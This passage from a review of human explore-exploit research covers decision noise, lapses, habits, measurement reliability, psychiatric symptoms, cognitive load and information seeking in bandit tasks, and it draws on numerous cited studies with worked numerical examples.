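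The estimate of ε doesn't depend much on the rest of the model. The best model for these 580 people used Thompson sampling and the next best used UCB, but the two models' estimates of ε correlated at 0.87 in short rounds and 0.85 in long ones.

People who scored as more impulsive on a standard questionnaire had higher values of ε (r = 0.17, or 0.12 after accounting for age and IQ). The link was strongest for questions about acting without thinking. But impulsivity was not detectably related to how much ε increased with the horizon (p = 0.77). Impulsive people chose more randomly even when they had only one pick and so nothing to gain from exploring. This suggests that impulsivity is linked to a general tendency to choose carelessly, not to random exploration.

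The researchers also report that exploration increased people's rewards overall. The first pick in long rounds earned less than the single pick in short rounds, but the average over all six picks was higher. This shows that people used what they learned. However, they could have earned the higher average by trying new trees and returning to the best one, so the result doesn't show that choosing the low-value tree was a good way to learn.

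### Lapses and changing states

Someone whose attention lapses picks at random, so lapses produce the same choices as value-free exploration. Lapses differ from softmax noise in their effect on easy choices. When one machine is 8 points ahead, someone with a noise scale of 4 chooses it 88% of the time. Either doubling the noise scale or adding lapses on 39% of choices would lower this to 73%. When the machine is 30 points ahead, the noisier person chooses it 98% of the time, but the person with lapses chooses it only 80% of the time.

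Easy choices are therefore a good test, because if lapses caused the whole horizon effect, people in long games would often choose machines that are far behind. In the tree-picking experiment, which used a different task, ε rose by 3.5 percentage points, a tenth of the increase this example requires.

A constant lapse rate may also be unnecessary in models of human learning. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* compared versions of a learning model with and without one. Adding the lapse rate made the model's predictions slightly worse, by less than the standard error of the difference. People may still have lapsed occasionally, because the softmax term can account for occasional slips when few choices are easy.

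*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* distinguishes true lapses, caused by inattention or motor error, from apparent lapses that may result from biases left by earlier choices. In the drift-diffusion model, such a bias can move the starting point of the running total. In the earlier table, a person who starts at zero has a 12% chance of choosing a machine that is 8 points behind. Starting halfway to the wrong threshold raises this to 36%, even though the person attends to the evidence throughout.

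Attention and strategy can also change over time. A hidden Markov model assumes that a chooser moves between states that the analyst can't observe directly. Each state has its own pattern of choices, and the chooser tends to stay in it for several choices. *Sex differences in learning from exploration* applied such a model to mice, with exploration as one state and exploitation as another. The researchers object to labelling every choice of a lower-value option as exploration. They argue that an animal with a goal other than reward would make choices unrelated to reward, whereas the errors of an animal trying to maximise reward would still depend on reward.

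The lengths of runs on one option can reveal changing states without a model of values. If someone switches with the same probability q at every choice, a run of n choices has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q, so longer runs are steadily rarer. Someone who moves between a stable state and a restless one will have more very short and very long runs than a constant q would produce. A softmax model with a single τ would give this person an intermediate noise level that describes neither state. *Beyond reward learning deficits* used run lengths to study people in the early stages of psychosis, who explored more than other participants because their strategies were less stable over time.

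Like boredom, changing states can explain the horizon effect only if long games push people into the more variable state. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* suggests another possibility, based on monkeys that had to discover a rule that changed after 15 correct choices. It attributes their occasional lapses during stable periods to the same constant level of exploration that helps them find a new rule. The lapses did not become more frequent in the ten choices before a change, so the monkeys don't seem to have been anticipating it. If this account is right, a process that is useful overall can produce lapses that don't help when they occur.

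### A strategy or a harder calculation?

Response times suggest that reward has less influence on the first choice of a long game, but they don't show why. People may reduce that influence because variety is useful when more choices follow, or they may be trying to plan six choices ahead and doing it badly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the evidence in their model could consist of imagined futures. A person imagines what might happen after choosing each machine, adds up the payoffs, and repeats this until one machine is clearly ahead. If so, a longer horizon could increase noise without serving any purpose. Suppose each imagined payoff varies around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The total for a future with one payoff then has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the total for a future with six has one of 8 × √6, or about 20.

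In a [2 2] game, the reward at stake in the first choice barely grows with the horizon, because the person can play the better-looking machine on the remaining five plays whichever machine they choose first. The noise in the comparison therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 while the signal stays about the same. This is close to the factor of 2.2 to 2.3 that Feng and colleagues found with the softmax model. To keep the same accuracy, the person would need to imagine six times as many futures.

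The match may be a coincidence. The same calculation predicts that noise grows by another 35% between horizon 6 and horizon 11, but in Warren and colleagues' placebo sessions it rose by 50% in [2 2] games and not at all in [1 3] games. The calculation also makes the evidence noisier without weakening the signal, so, like any account based on greater fluctuation, it has difficulty explaining the nearly constant threshold.

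Response times count against laborious planning as the source of the extra variability. If people tried to work through more possible futures in long games, they should take longer over the first free choice, even when the averages are equal. In both drift-diffusion studies, younger adults had shorter baseline response times in long games, and older adults' times did not change. People may give up on planning when it looks too hard, but then their variability comes from a decision to spend less effort rather than from a failed calculation.

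Putting in less effort can be sensible. Choosing the worse machine loses points in both kinds of game, but in a long game the person also learns something and can switch afterwards. Careful comparison is therefore worth less on the first of six choices than when there is only one. Someone who adjusts their care to how much it matters will be more variable in long games without intending to explore. The results of *Adaptive tuning* are consistent with this, since people had more choice noise where it did less harm and less learning noise where it did more. The researchers caution that people may not be aware of these adjustments or in control of them.

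Noise can also help without anyone regulating it. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) found that moderate random noise in artificial neural networks helped them adapt to uncertain conditions they hadn't been trained on. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain reasons by randomly sampling possible hypotheses, which would make variability part of how thinking works. Such benefits don't show that people raise their noise to get them. Learning noise fell in the volatile condition, although we might expect people to keep more of it when payoffs drift if noise helps them cope with change.

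The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the stakes. Paying ten times as much for every point multiplies both the loss from a poor first choice and the value of the information it provides by ten, so people who use randomness as a strategy have no reason to use less of it. If the randomness instead comes from errors or from saving effort, higher stakes give people a reason to take more care, and the difference in noise between short and long games should shrink.

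Practice and planning aids offer similar tests. Errors should become rarer as people learn how to approach long games, or when the screen shows the expected total for each plan, but useful randomness should persist. Time limits and memory load make the calculation harder. If choices are more variable in long games because those games demand more computation, these limits should increase noise more in long games than in short ones. If people deliberately adjust their randomness and doing so takes effort, the same limits should reduce the horizon effect.

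## Do different people and different tasks give the same picture?

Most of the results so far are averages over groups of people. Researchers also use bandit tasks to measure individuals, for instance to test whether anxious people explore less. That works only if a person's score reflects something lasting about them. If the score is supposed to describe exploration in general, different tasks should also rank people in a similar order.

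Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested both assumptions with 175 people, who completed three bandit tasks and repeated them six weeks later. One was an 80-game version of the Horizon Task. Another was a two-armed bandit based on Gershman's, with 30 rounds of ten choices, in which the average payoff drifted for one machine, both or neither. The third was a restless bandit, a single run of 200 choices among four machines whose average payoffs all drifted. No task kept earlier payoffs on the screen.

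### Testing the same people again

Retest reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. At 1, the second session would reproduce every difference found in the first, and at 0 the first session would predict nothing about the second. Witte and colleagues found these values:

| Task | Preference for the less certain option | Weight on reward |
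|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task (change from 1 choice left to 6) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Restless bandit | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the Horizon Task, the two columns correspond to directed and random exploration, since giving reward less weight is the same as choosing with more noise. The other tasks have no short-horizon condition to subtract, so the weight on reward only measures how consistently someone picks the option that looks better. How often people switched machines, a much cruder measure, was more reliable than any of these, with reliabilities of 0.56 to 0.69.

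The subtraction explains part of the Horizon Task's poor result. If two scores have the same spread, the same reliability ρ and a correlation of r with each other, then

reliability of the difference = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share, which includes much of what is stable about the person, but it keeps the measurement error of both. In long games alone, the weight on reward had a reliability of 0.61. If short games were equally reliable and the two weights correlated at 0.56, the difference would have a reliability of 0.11, which matches the observed value. But this doesn't explain the result for directed exploration, whose reliability fell from 0.30 to 0.18 when Witte and colleagues used only the long games.

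Low reliability doesn't undermine the average effect of the horizon. If everyone's information bonus grew by about the same amount, the average increase would be clear even though the small differences between people would be lost in measurement error. Directed exploration appeared in both of Witte and colleagues' sessions. The evidence for random exploration, measured as a drop in the weight on reward, was weaker. The estimated drop was 0.74 in the first session (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and −0.07 in the second (−0.86 to 0.71).

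The intervals overlap, so the effect may not have disappeared, and studies with far more data have found it clearly. If it did disappear, the extra noise in the first session may have been errors that faded with practice. Alternatively, participants may have noticed that exploring was of no use in this version of the task and stopped doing it.

### How far the tasks agree

People's preference for uncertain options correlated moderately (0.39) between the two tasks with drifting payoffs. The Horizon Task's measure of directed exploration correlated with that preference at only 0.12 and 0.17. Because the measures are unreliable, the highest correlation to expect, even if they measured the same thing, is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That limit is 0.51 for the two drifting tasks and 0.39 for the Horizon Task paired with either of them. Measurement error could therefore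 account for much of the disagreement between the drifting tasks, but for less of their disagreement with the Horizon Task.

When Witte and colleagues simplified their models and combined the tasks statistically, they found a stable general factor for the weight on reward, with a correlation of 0.78 between sessions. This factor describes how consistently people choose the better-looking option, which is not the same as random exploration. A general factor for directed exploration was harder to find. They could fit the model with both factors only to the second session, and the Horizon Task contributed almost nothing to measuring directed exploration.

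Agreement is weaker still when the tasks are less alike. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five tasks and four self-report measures, and the journal accepted their plan before they ran the study. The tasks included a bandit, one in which people open boxes until they decide to stop, and one in which they either observe an outcome or bet on it each turn. Among the 254 people who returned after a month, correlations between sessions ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for the behavioural measures.

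Only one pair of tasks, the bandit and a search game about aliens, showed reliable correlations, and these were just 0.17 and 0.23. For most other pairs of tasks, the data ruled out a correlation as high as 0.2. The questionnaires didn't predict behaviour in the tasks either. People evidently have fairly stable ways of approaching each task, but Anvari and colleagues found no sign of a general tendency to explore.

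Research on risk-taking has a similar problem. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and finds that behavioural measures are considerably less stable over time than self-reports.

### When exploring hardly pays

In the restless bandit, participants in Witte and colleagues' study avoided uncertain machines in both sessions, although simulations showed that choosing them more often would have earned more points. In the two-armed bandit, people favoured the less certain machine on average but began to avoid it after about five choices.

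In long games of the Horizon Task, people had almost no preference for or against the unfamiliar machine. The estimated weight on information was 0.32 in the first session and −0.15 in the second, and the second estimate was indistinguishable from zero. These weights were 0.81 and 1.18 higher than in short games, so the short-game weights must have been roughly −0.5 and −1.3. People avoided the unfamiliar machine when information was useless and stopped avoiding it when information could help. This counts as directed exploration under the usual definition, but these people were not giving up points to learn, unlike the students in the original experiment, who gave up 8 points for information.

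One reason may be that participants had little to gain. In Witte and colleagues' games, trying the less familiar machine first in a long game never changed which machine had the higher observed average. In Zajkowski and colleagues' games, it did 12.5% of the time, and about a quarter of those changes were for the worse.

Such low figures are unsurprising given the design of the original task. After the instructed plays in a [1 3] game, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is 8 × √(1 + 1/3), or 9.2 points. If the true averages differ by 4 points, the worse machine looks better 33% of the time. This falls to 10% at a difference of 12 points and to almost zero at 30. The average over the five differences in the original experiment is 13%, so a participant who simply picks the machine with the higher observed average chooses the better one in about seven games out of eight.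 A low information bonus in this task may therefore reflect good judgement rather than a dislike of exploring.

Witte and colleagues recommend drifting payoffs, smaller differences between machines and noisier outcomes, all of which give people more to learn. But drifting payoffs bring back the long sequences of free choices in which habits are hard to distinguish from exploration.

### Habits that look like exploration

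Someone with a repetition bias tends to choose the same option again regardless of its value. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift repeats a choice after a better-than-expected outcome and switches after a worse-than-expected one.

Suppose one machine has given 62, 60, 64 and then 44 points, an average of 57.5, and another has given 52 in its only play. A person annoyed by the 44 switches to the second machine, which looks 5.5 points worse and which they know less about. If a model leaves out this habit of switching after a low reward, the choice will look like a sign that they value information. Repetition has the opposite effect, because people who keep choosing the same machine are choosing the one they know best, which looks like avoiding uncertainty.

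Paunov and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, designed a task to separate these influences. Participants made 96 choices in a row between two options. Each option's average was 30, 50 or 70 points and jumped without warning about every 24 choices. Every eight free choices were followed by four instructed ones, which weakened the usual link between how good an option looked and how well people knew it. The 56 people in the analysis completed two sessions, ten days apart on average, the second in a brain scanner.

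The researchers first calculated what an ideal learner would believe after each payoff. This was a reasonable stand-in for the participants, whose occasional guesses about an option's average matched the ideal learner's 61% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They then predicted whether each person would repeat the last choice or switch. The full model gave an average probability of 71.8% to the choices people made. The table shows how far this fell when the researchers removed one influence, and how well each person's sensitivity to that influence in one session predicted it in the other:

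| Influence removed | Fall in average probability (percentage points) | Correlation between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected reward | 7.28 | 0.62 |
| Repetition bias | 5.72 | 0.66 |
| Last payoff better or worse than expected | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Size of that surprise, in either direction | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Relative uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Repetition mattered about 50 times as much as relative uncertainty. The good or bad surprise behind win-stay-lose-shift mattered about four times as much as relative uncertainty. When the researchers left repetition and win-stay-lose-shift out of the model, the estimated effect of relative uncertainty grew.

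The figure for repetition is probably too high. The researchers expressed each influence relative to its average before fitting the model. The option someone has just chosen usually has the higher expected reward, so some of this average advantage will count as repetition. Paunov and colleagues also point out that people may repeat a choice because they value the option more than the ideal learner does. But even after a large correction, the figure for repetition would be much higher than the one for uncertainty.

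*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* also finds that such habits are fairly stable. In its bandit task, the reliability was 0.53 for staying after a win and 0.48 for shifting after a loss, but only 0.23 for how often people chose the better option.

In Paunov and colleagues' task, people also repeated their last choice more and relied more on win-stay-lose-shift when they were more uncertain overall. The hybrid model predicts that total uncertainty weakens the influence of reward, but adding an interaction between the two to the model of people's choices did not improve its predictions (t(55) = 0.65). With 56 people, the effect could be too small to detect. If people fall back on habits when they are unsure, a model without those habits may treat the resulting choices as random exploration.

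Habits can affect the Horizon Task too. If the order of the instructed plays in a [1 3] game is random, the last one is on the more familiar machine three times out of four. Anyone who tends to repeat the last play will therefore seem to avoid information. The subtraction removes this effect only if the habit is equally strong at both horizons.

### A zero average made of opposite preferences

On average, participants in Paunov and colleagues' study slightly avoided the less certain option (p = 0.01). Individual preferences ranged from clear avoidance to clear seeking and were partly stable (the correlation of 0.49 in the table). In reviews published with the paper, the reviewers called the sample small and said the researchers interpreted the stability of the uncertainty effects too generously. With 56 people, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with true values from about 0.26 to 0.67.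 That is enough to show that some people consistently like uncertainty more than others, but not to measure any one person's preference precisely.

Pooling people with opposite preferences can also inflate the estimate of decision noise. Suppose half of a group has an information bonus of 8 points, the other half has a bonus of −8, and everyone has a noise scale of 4. When the two machines' averages are equal, the first half choose the informative machine 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the group chooses it 50% of the time. When the informative machine is 8 points ahead, the figures are 98% and 50%, or 74% for the group. A single softmax curve that matches both group figures has no information bonus and a noise scale of 7.6, so an analyst who fitted it would wrongly conclude that people ignore information and choose almost twice as noisily as any of them does.

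Fitting each person separately avoids this but needs a lot of data. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, only 47 of 82 students chose the informative machine more often in long games than in short ones, and 57 chose the lower-average machine more often. Some of the others may have explored too, but played too few games for it to show. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, gave 416 people 80 games each. The information bonus rose by 6.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across people. If the increases follow a bell curve, the bonus rose for about 70% of people. But if the reliability was only 0.30, as in Witte and colleagues' study, most of that spread is measurement error, and about 83% of people would have a true increase above zero.

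### Discounting, anxiety and depression

People who heavily discount delayed rewards should explore less, since the benefits of exploring come later. The study of 82 students measured discounting with questions such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. As expected, students who discounted more steeply tended to do less directed exploration (r = −0.30, p = 0.007). Discounting was not linked to random exploration (r = 0.04).

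In theory, however, discounting should affect how often people choose the informative machine in long games, and the two were unrelated there (r = −0.01). They were correlated in games with one choice left (r = 0.35), where information has no use. The researchers suggest that people who discount steeply also like risk, which would make them more interested in the unfamiliar machine in both short and long games and cancel out the effect of discounting in long ones. They didn't measure risk-taking, so this explanation is untested.

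Smith and colleagues found the same pattern for symptoms. People with more depression or anxiety at the time of testing showed less directed exploration. The fitted slopes correspond to correlations of about −0.15, so symptoms account for about 2% of the variation between people. Again the difference came mainly from the single-choice games, where people with more symptoms sought slightly more information (r = 0.14 for anxiety and 0.11 for depression). A low score for directed exploration can therefore come from seeking unneeded information in single-choice games as well as from exploring too little in longer ones. Random exploration had no relation to any symptom measure.

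Fan and colleagues divided anxiety into components. In both of their experiments, people with more somatic anxiety (physical symptoms such as sweating and trembling) had a weaker preference for the less certain machine (p = 0.034 and p = 0.032). An increase of one standard deviation in somatic anxiety reduced this preference by about half of its average size in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. People with more somatic anxiety also responded more strongly to differences in value, so they chose less randomly. Worry and rumination had no detectable effect.

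Paunov and colleagues also found that anxious people avoided uncertainty more (r = −0.32 for current anxiety), but they tested many questionnaire scales without correcting for the number of comparisons. Other results conflict with these. Witte and colleagues found no significant link between exploration and anxiety or depression when they combined their tasks. Their largest correlation, 0.18, was between anxiety and directed exploration in the Horizon Task, and was opposite in direction to Smith and colleagues' result. According to *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, people with more somatic anxiety want more information when they can't use it. *Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* reports no general increase in information seeking with anxiety, only a stronger response to large changes. Stable and changing tasks might well give different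 results for this reason.

*Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 studies with 4,945 participants. Of the 17 studies on depression, six found more exploration, four found less and seven found no link. The results for psychosis looked more consistent, with eight of ten studies finding more exploration. But most of those eight used tasks in which the better option changes without warning, and they counted errors, switches or fitted noise as exploration. The one study that used the Horizon Task, with 108 patients and 33 controls, found less directed exploration in patients (p = 0.003) and no difference in random exploration (p = 0.40). The other studies may have measured general difficulty with their tasks.

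Differences in ability could produce the same confusion in people without a diagnosis. In Smith and colleagues' study, people who did better on tests of careful reasoning had less decision noise at both horizons (r from −0.25 to −0.39), but their noise increased with the horizon as much as other people's did. Impulsivity showed the same pattern in the tree-picking task. Witte and colleagues found that people with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and update information for a short time, gave reward more weight (r = 0.37) and had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (r = −0.24). Memory alone could create a correlation of about −0.09 between symptoms and the weight on reward, not much weaker than several correlations that researchers have attributed to exploration.

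## What do time pressure and mental load do to exploration?

People with a larger working memory gave reward more weight in Witte and colleagues' tasks, but a correlation can't show that memory was the cause. Experimenters can test whether it was by occupying people's memory, or hurrying them, while they choose.

Directed exploration requires people to track how much they know about each option and weigh that against reward. Random exploration requires neither. If only directed exploration takes deliberation, mental load and time pressure should reduce the information bonus but leave the horizon's effect on noise unchanged. An older view treats exploitation as a habit that people must override to explore at all, which predicts that load reduces both kinds of exploration. Load may also simply cause mistakes, which would increase noise whether or not exploring is useful.

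### Remembering digits while choosing

Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019), in *Should we control?*, gave 25 students a three-deck card task with six instructed plays at the start of each game. Before the free choices, the students memorised nine digits. After each free choice, they saw one of the digits and had to report the next one in the sequence. The digits came in random order on one day (high load) and ran from 1 to 9 on another (low load). Students reported the correct digit 49% of the time under high load and 99% under low load. They took about twice as long to choose a deck under high load.

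The table shows the first free choice. The first three rows come from games in which the students had already played one deck four times, another twice and the third never. The last row comes from games in which they had played each deck twice. The final column is calculated as explained below.

| First free choice | Low load | High load | Low load plus 25% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen deck | 47% | 34% | 35% |
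| Seen deck with the higher average | 40% | 46% | 42% |
| Seen deck with the lower average | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Any deck below the highest average (equal information) | 27% | 37% | 37% |

All four differences between low and high load were statistically significant (p from 0.0009 to 0.031). By the usual labels, directed exploration fell and random exploration rose. Blind guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because it would move each of the first three figures towards one third, but the figure for the better seen deck moved further from it.

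A stronger tendency to repeat the last play fits the figures better. The last instructed play is never on the unseen deck, and it is on the best-looking of the seen decks only as often as expected by chance. The final column shows the figures expected if students behaved as they did under low load in three quarters of games and repeated the last instructed deck in the rest. The one-quarter share was chosen to fit the data, but this single change roughly matches all four figures. Students did stay with the same deck more often under high load (58% of free choices against 53%, p = 0.042), and the difference was clearest on the first free choice.

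Cogliati Dezza and colleagues fitted a model with no term for repetition. Under mental load, the weight on information fell from 4.8 to −2.8 (p = 0.039), while softmax noise didn't detectably change (p = 0.94). They concluded that load interferes with combining information and reward but doesn't make the choice itself more random.

The equal-information games don't fit that conclusion. The weight on information can't affect choices in those games, yet students chose lower-average decks more often under load. Simulations of the fitted model did not reproduce this increase. A model with a separate weight on reward did, but none of its estimates differed between the two loads. The researchers suggest that they had too few choices to estimate the extra parameter. More choices would not have helped, because only the ratio of each weight to the noise scale affects choice, as in the ordinary softmax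 rule.

Forgetting is another possible cause, since earlier payoffs didn't stay on the screen and students had to remember them along with the digits. Students couldn't predict how many free choices they would get, which varied from one to six, so the experiment can't distinguish random exploration from a general increase in randomness, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Choosing within 400 milliseconds

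In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people play 40 rounds of 20 choices among four options. People had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in the others, where they earned nothing if they were late. The researchers varied the average and spread of the options' payoffs separately, so an option could be uncertain without being good.

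Time pressure changed all three influences on choice that the model measured:

| Influence on choice | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus, in reward per unit of uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.15 lower |
| Sensitivity to value | 9.2 | 7.3 | 1.2 to 2.6 lower |
| Tendency to repeat the last choice | 1.58 | 1.91 | 0.19 to 0.46 higher |

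The drop in sensitivity to value is equivalent to about 26% more noise. It also means the tendency to repeat the last choice grew more than the table suggests. The reward needed to overcome that tendency rose by about half.

The smaller uncertainty bonus supports the first half of the prediction, and so do the choices themselves. When all four options had the same average payoff, the odds of choosing the one with the most variable payoffs were 1.44 times as high without a time limit as with one. People also chose uncertain options more slowly, and this slowing was weaker under time pressure, which suggests that they need time to take uncertainty into account. However, Wu and colleagues point out that in an earlier study with two options, people chose faster when one was more uncertain than the other.

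The increase in noise is harder to interpret as exploration. Wu and colleagues define random exploration as the inverse of sensitivity to value, so by their definition exploration rose. Yet under time pressure people made less varied choices and earned less. They often repeated options that had just paid badly, so they learned nothing about the others. The 400-millisecond limit probably also caused some wrong key presses.

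Every round had 20 choices, so the experiment can't show whether the added noise responds to the horizon. The experiment did vary uncertainty, but the main model used one noise level for each time condition, so it didn't test whether noise rose with uncertainty.

### Hidden outcomes and more options

In *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022) made the bandit itself more demanding, rather than adding a second task, such as remembering digits, that competes for attention. Their 95 students chose among either four or eight segments of a circle, each with a fixed chance of paying a nickel. The results of earlier plays either stayed on the screen or disappeared. As in the Horizon Task, instructed plays controlled what students knew before their first free choice.

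With four segments and visible results, the students had a small positive uncertainty bonus. The fitted values imply that they would give up only about 1 percentage point in their chance of winning to choose an untried segment over one they had tried once. Hiding the results reduced the bonus to roughly zero (95.5% probability of a decrease) and may have raised noise by about 30% (88% probability). There was stronger evidence that doubling the number of segments reduced the bonus (99.8% probability), and noise, if anything, fell. Neither change had a clear effect on repetition.

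Brown and colleagues argue that people anticipate a demanding task and give up exploring to protect their ability to exploit. The students' choices didn't move towards chance, as they should have if the students had simply become overwhelmed. In simulations, exploring less also earned more in circles of four or eight segments. This makes the result with eight segments a weaker test of mental load, because students could have explored less just to earn more. Hiding the results is a cleaner test because it changes what people must remember without changing which choices are best. But its effects were less certain, partly because the analysis used only one free choice from each of a student's eight blocks. All blocks had 30 free choices, so again there was no short horizon to compare.

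*In search of lost memories*, by Ten, Sakaki and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that found no such effect on the information bonus. In it, 197 people searched a grid of 121 tiles on which neighbouring tiles had similar payoffs. In half of the blocks, each payoff disappeared from view after 400 milliseconds. People searched closer to their previous choice in those blocks, but there was no reliable change in the uncertainty bonus or softmax noise (p > 0.24 for both), or in the number of exact repeats (p = 0.077). People with better working memory had a larger uncertainty bonus (p = 0.039), whether or not payoffs stayed visible.

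Ten and colleagues suggest that hiding the payoffs may not have been demanding enough, since it didn't significantly lower average earnings. Their model also differs from the others in letting memories of payoffs become less precise, which happened more when the payoffs were hidden. A model that assumed perfect memory might have counted some of the resulting mistakes as noisier choice.

### Avoiding uncertainty when everything is uncertain

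If considering uncertainty takes effort, people might do less of it even when they aren't rushed or distracted. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* tested this with 194 people and a simulated room containing four tables. Each table held two decks with different proportions of, for example, orange and blue cards. On each turn, people chose between two of the tables and turned over one card at the table they chose. After a random number of turns, one colour became valuable, and people earned $0.25 for each table on which they picked the deck with more cards of that colour. They earned nothing while exploring, so their only reason to choose a table was to learn.

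The ideal rule is to choose the table where the next card should reduce uncertainty most. A simpler rule, choosing the table one is more uncertain about, predicted choices better for 125 of the 194 people. But people followed the simpler rule only while their combined uncertainty about the two tables was fairly low. At medium levels of combined uncertainty they showed little preference, and at high levels they strongly preferred the table they knew more about. A preliminary group of 62 people showed the same reversal.

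Avoiding uncertainty was associated with faster decisions. People who avoided uncertainty more when it was high also did slightly better on the final test, but these were often the same people who sought it out most when it was low, which helps learning. Once the researchers adjusted for that tendency, more avoidance was associated with poorer learning, so the avoidance itself may have impaired it.

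The researchers explain the pattern as a way to save mental resources. To compare two tables, a person has to recall the cards from four decks and judge how conclusive they are, which is hardest when the person is very unsure about both tables. Thinking longer is worthwhile only if it improves learning enough. With $0.25 at stake, a choice that raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points is worth half a cent, so someone might reasonably not bother to work out which choice is better.

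This explains why people would stop comparing, but a person who stopped comparing would choose at random or fall back on a habit. To avoid the more uncertain table consistently, people need some way to tell which one it is. Repeating a choice may be an easy substitute, because a table someone has just visited is often one they know better. People repeated their choices often and quickly, and those who repeated more also avoided uncertainty more when it was high. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* similarly proposes that people with less time to respond use simpler rules that depend less on the situation in front of them.

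The evidence for resource saving is still indirect, because the card-table study measured deliberation but did not vary how demanding it was. The study does show that high uncertainty can produce a systematic bias. An analyst who assumed a constant information bonus would mistake some of this bias for noise. In the same study, forgetting instead made choices more random without pushing them towards either table.

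### Is the added noise exploration?

The information bonus fell in three of the four bandit experiments, which is fair support for the idea that directed exploration takes effort. The evidence that time pressure and mental load leave random exploration unchanged is much weaker, because fitted noise rose under time pressure and low-value choices rose under digit load. People who lack the time or mental resources to seek information may let their choices vary instead, because this takes less effort. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that a shortage of mental resources promotes random exploration.

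Testing that would require varying load and horizon together. If people use noise as a substitute for directed exploration, load should increase noise when six choices remain but not when only one does. If load causes errors, it should increase noise at both horizons, even though exploring has no value when only one choice remains. None of the four bandit experiments made this comparison.

Looking only at the difference between horizons could mislead, as in the atomoxetine study. Suppose a person's noise has a standard deviation of 4 points at horizon 1 and 8 points at horizon 6:

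| Effect of load | Horizon 1 | Horizon 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 | 7.2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Halves the weight on reward | 8 | 16 | 8 |

Random exploration seems to fall in the second row and double in the third, although load has the same effect at both horizons in each row. The rise at horizon 1 shows the general effect of load, so a study has to report that rise as well as the difference between horizons.

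In related experiments, people showed little sign of substituting noise for information seeking. When Zajkowski and colleagues disrupted frontopolar cortex, directed exploration fell in long games with no detectable rise in noise. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports that load made choices more random in a task where people learned when to press a button and when to hold back. Load didn't make information more useful in that task, so the added randomness looks like error.

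A missing horizon effect would also need careful interpretation. Wang (2020), in *An Investigation of Decision Noise and Horizon-Adaptive Exploration in the Explore-Exploit Dilemma*, describes experiments in which people saw the machines' payoffs without making the plays that revealed them. These people adjusted neither kind of exploration to the horizon, even if they had already played the usual version. Load might likewise stop people from using the horizon at all, and we could then learn little from the remaining noise about how they explore when undistracted. But noise that rises under load and stays the same whether one choice remains or six doesn't meet the definition of random exploration, and is better read as error.

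## When do people seek information they cannot use?

An information bonus doesn't show why a person wants information. Researchers who study exploration usually assume that the person wants it to make better choices later. People also seek information that can't improve any later choice, and researchers have to separate this behavior from exploration before they can measure either.

The instrumental value of a piece of information is the reward it is expected to add by improving later choices:

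instrumental value = average reward when choosing after learning − reward of the best choice without learning

Suppose the diner from the earlier example has one dinner left and can first find out whether the new restaurant is worth 40 or 70. With that information, the diner can expect 65 points on average. Without it, the best choice is the known restaurant, which gives 60, so the information is worth 5 points. It would be worth nothing if no dinners remained, or if no answer could change the diner's choice. For example, if the new restaurant were worth either 40 or 55, the diner would go to the known one regardless.

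### Paying to know a result early

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people could get early information about a lottery whose result they knew was already fixed. Each round gave them an equal chance of winning 20 Australian cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose between two sets of cards. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The wait was equally long whichever set they chose.

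The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. Someone who always chose it at 5 cents would therefore give up a quarter of their expected winnings without changing their chance of winning.

The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative set in 44% of rounds. They strongly preferred it when it was free and chose it less often as the price rose. On average they gave up 2.9% of their available winnings, or roughly 30 cents over an hour. In a second experiment, 40 other people also gave up an average of 2.75%.

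Bennett and colleagues point out that people sometimes bought the information even at 5 cents. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who chooses with some noise will occasionally buy something worthless. But noise alone can't explain a strong preference for free information, or a purchase rate above half at any price. A model in which choices depended only on money and softmax noise had a BIC of 2,212. Adding a penalty for remaining uncertain lowered the BIC to 1,209, and the larger model fit better for 37 of the 40 people. It still fit better when the free rounds were excluded (718 against 1,032).

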